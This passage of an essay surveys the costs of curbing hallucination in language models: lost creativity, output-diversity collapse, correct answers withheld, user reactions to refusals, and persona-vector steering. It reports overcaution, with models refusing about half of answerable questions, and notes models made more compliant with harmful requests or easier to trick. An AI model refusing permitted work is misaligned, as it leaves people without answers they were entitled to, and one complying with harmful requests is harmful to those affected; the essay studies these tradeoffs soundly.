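*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes the stronger claim that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" because both depend on how often a model chooses unlikely tokens. This is a fair description of a program that uses one temperature for everything, but a developer can set a low temperature for a reference list and a high one for a story.

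The conflict also seems to be milder in models that know more. *CREATE* (2026) tests how well models link ideas through chains of factual relations. The models' scores necessarily fell as the researchers discarded chains with false links, because those chains had counted towards the scores. But when only entirely true chains counted, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept much more of their scores than the open models did.

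### Better stories that resemble one another

Many people complain that chatbots all write alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this in Olmo 3, a family of open models with versions released from each stage of training. They had each version write 16 replies to the same prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning, from 0 (identical) to 1 (dissimilar).

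For story prompts, the average distance fell from 0.54 before post-training to about 0.20 after it. By another measure, the 16 stories amounted to about 7 different ones before and fewer than 3 after. A language model acting as judge preferred the later stories in more than 97% of comparisons, but a user who asked for several would get much the same story each time.

Some lost variety is not worth keeping, such as 16 different wrong answers to a sum. Karouzos and colleagues therefore checked how much of the fall in variety remained when they looked only at correct replies. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% of the fall remained, so most of the lost variety had consisted of errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so the range of correct replies had narrowed too.

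How much variety a model lost depended heavily on its training examples. One version, fine-tuned on reasoning written by just two other models, lost an average of 62% of its variety at that stage across 15 tasks. Further fine-tuning on examples from more sources reduced the loss to 38%. A version trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of its variety, but its stories were no better than the original model's.

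These figures show that training can make good writing uniform for reasons unrelated to truth. They don't show how reducing hallucination affects a model's prose, because post-training has many aims besides truthfulness. Some of the damage can be reversed. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) trains a model to switch, at suitable points in a text, to the freer style it had before post-training. Human raters found the results more creative than ordinary output in 70.3% of comparisons.

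### Correct answers withheld

The most direct loss is of correct answers, because a cautious model declines some questions it could have answered. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the questions each attempted, but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half.

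Whether declining half the questions is excessive depends on what the model would have answered. GPT-5-mini's caution on SimpleQA lost it about 6 correct answers per 100 questions but prevented up to 57 wrong ones. That is worthwhile for most purposes, and much of the loss was probably unavoidable, since the model had little way to distinguish its correct guesses from its wrong ones. Wei and colleagues' reward for abstaining led to a similar loss of correct answers.

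Other methods lose more of the answers a model could have given. In a small test described in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when the evidence was missing eliminated GPT-4o's hallucinations on 50 questions, but the model also declined 10% of those it could have answered from the evidence provided. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers found a direction for abstention in Llama 3.1's internal activity and steered the model along it. The model then abstained on 98% of questions that had answers, compared with 9% when they steered it in a random direction. This kind of steering is applied with equal strength to every question, whether or not the model can answer it.

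A model can hallucinate less without giving fewer correct answers. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave a matching description of the subject in 38.8% of cases. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined many questions where Gemma made something up. Gemma's extra guesses gave it no advantage, though the comparison doesn't show what would happen if Gemma were more cautious, since the two are different models.

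### How people react to doubt

A developer can lose customers even when its model is right to say "I don't know". In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed people pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events on which the model had no information. One reply admitted this, and the other gave false information. The instructions explained which kind of reply was false, yet people preferred it in 69.6% of 355 choices. In another version, participants then had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen reply was true, with a 30-second delay if they were wrong. They still preferred the false reply in 68% of choices.

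Most people probably don't want to be misinformed. The participants earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work and had no use for the information, so they may have picked whichever reply looked more complete. In their comments, they said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance, and they rated accuracy as more important than confidence. Training on quick preferences like these would still reward the false reply.

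Nahar and colleagues ran a more realistic study with 599 people in the United States. Each person read 18 questions and replies, and rated the replies from 1 to 5. Some replies were true, some were false and some were refusals, and people weren't told which were false. True answers satisfied people most and refusals least, with false answers in between, although people rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. A bare "I'm unable to answer that question" scored about 1.2. When refusals were rare, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9. When the system refused twice as often, giving a reason made no clear difference.

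People also didn't rate the remaining answers as more accurate when the system sometimes refused. They were right, because half of those answers were false in every group. The researchers assigned refusals without regard to which questions the system was likely to get wrong, so participants got fewer answers but not more accurate ones. A fairer test would have the system refuse mainly where it would have been wrong, and would let people use it long enough to notice that the remaining answers were more accurate.

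Two summaries of earlier work suggest that this would matter. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people's own answers more accurate, but also made people less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. The experiment used these phrases regardless of whether the model's answer was correct. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites another study in which people trusted a system more, were more satisfied and did better at their task when the system expressed doubt appropriately than when it expressed too little or sounded too confident.

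### Steering during training, and after it

A method for suppressing hallucination can also damage abilities unrelated to truth. Anthropic's 2025 persona vectors study, by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, looked for a way to avoid this. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a program can find this direction from a plain-language description of the trait.

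A developer can subtract the vector while the model writes, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the training data would teach the model to make things up, the added vector already pushes the model that way, so training needs to change the weights less in that direction. The push then disappears when the developer removes the vector. Chen and Arditi recommended adding the vector during training because this better preserves accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test.

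Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this method in three Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on data that encouraged hallucination and added the vector at different strengths. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than about 2 points across strengths, and the text stayed coherent. But the method didn't reduce hallucination very much. Fine-tuning on such data had raised the scores for the unwanted traits to between 89% and 100%, and even at the greatest strength the hallucination score stayed at 70% or more in all three models. Because most of the hallucination remained, these results are weak evidence of what would be lost by removing it.

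The vector had a much larger effect on the models' compliance with harmful requests. At full strength, it cut the share they carried out from 61% to 22% in Llama, and from 72% to 4% and from 91% to 6% in the two Qwen models. Much of this drop may only have undone damage, because the hallucination data seems to have made the models more willing to carry out such requests. The result fits Gao and colleagues' idea that hallucination is partly a tendency to comply. The side effect was welcome here, but the researchers didn't report whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

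Subtracting the vector from the original models while they generated text kept the hallucination score below 6%, but Llama's coherence score fell to 40% at the greatest strength. The two methods started from different models, one trained to hallucinate and one not, and Tang, Murillo and colleagues measured MMLU only for steering during training. Their results therefore don't confirm that steering during training preserves general ability better than steering afterwards.

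Steering in the other direction, so that models refuse fewer harmless requests, also has risks. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that models steered this way largely kept their general abilities and still refused openly harmful requests, but were consistently easier to trick into helping with harmful ones.

### Separating the cost of caution from the cost of the method

For factual questions, the two kinds of loss are fairly easy to separate. Researchers can have a model answer the questions it declined, then sort them by how likely it was to be right. If it declined 100 questions on which it had a 10% chance of being right, it lost about 10 correct answers, which no method could have saved without better knowledge or more errors. If the chance was 90%, it lost about 90, and the method caused an avoidable loss unless an error would have been very serious.

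It would also help to apply several methods to the same model and adjust each until the model gives the same number of wrong answers. Any difference in the number of right answers would then come from the methods. The loss under the best method would be an upper limit on the unavoidable loss, since someone might still invent a better method.

Studies of creative writing need the same kind of matching. Researchers could train copies of one model by different methods until all of them gave equally few false citations, and train another copy for just as long towards an unrelated goal, such as tidy formatting. Readers who didn't know which copy was which would then judge several stories from each for quality and variety. If the stories from every truthful copy were duller than those from the copy trained on formatting, truthfulness itself would probably be the cause. If only some were duller,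 the cause would be the particular methods used to train them. The opposite effects of Chain-of-Verification and DoLa are weak evidence for the second outcome, because Banerjee and colleagues didn't match the methods for how much hallucination they removed.
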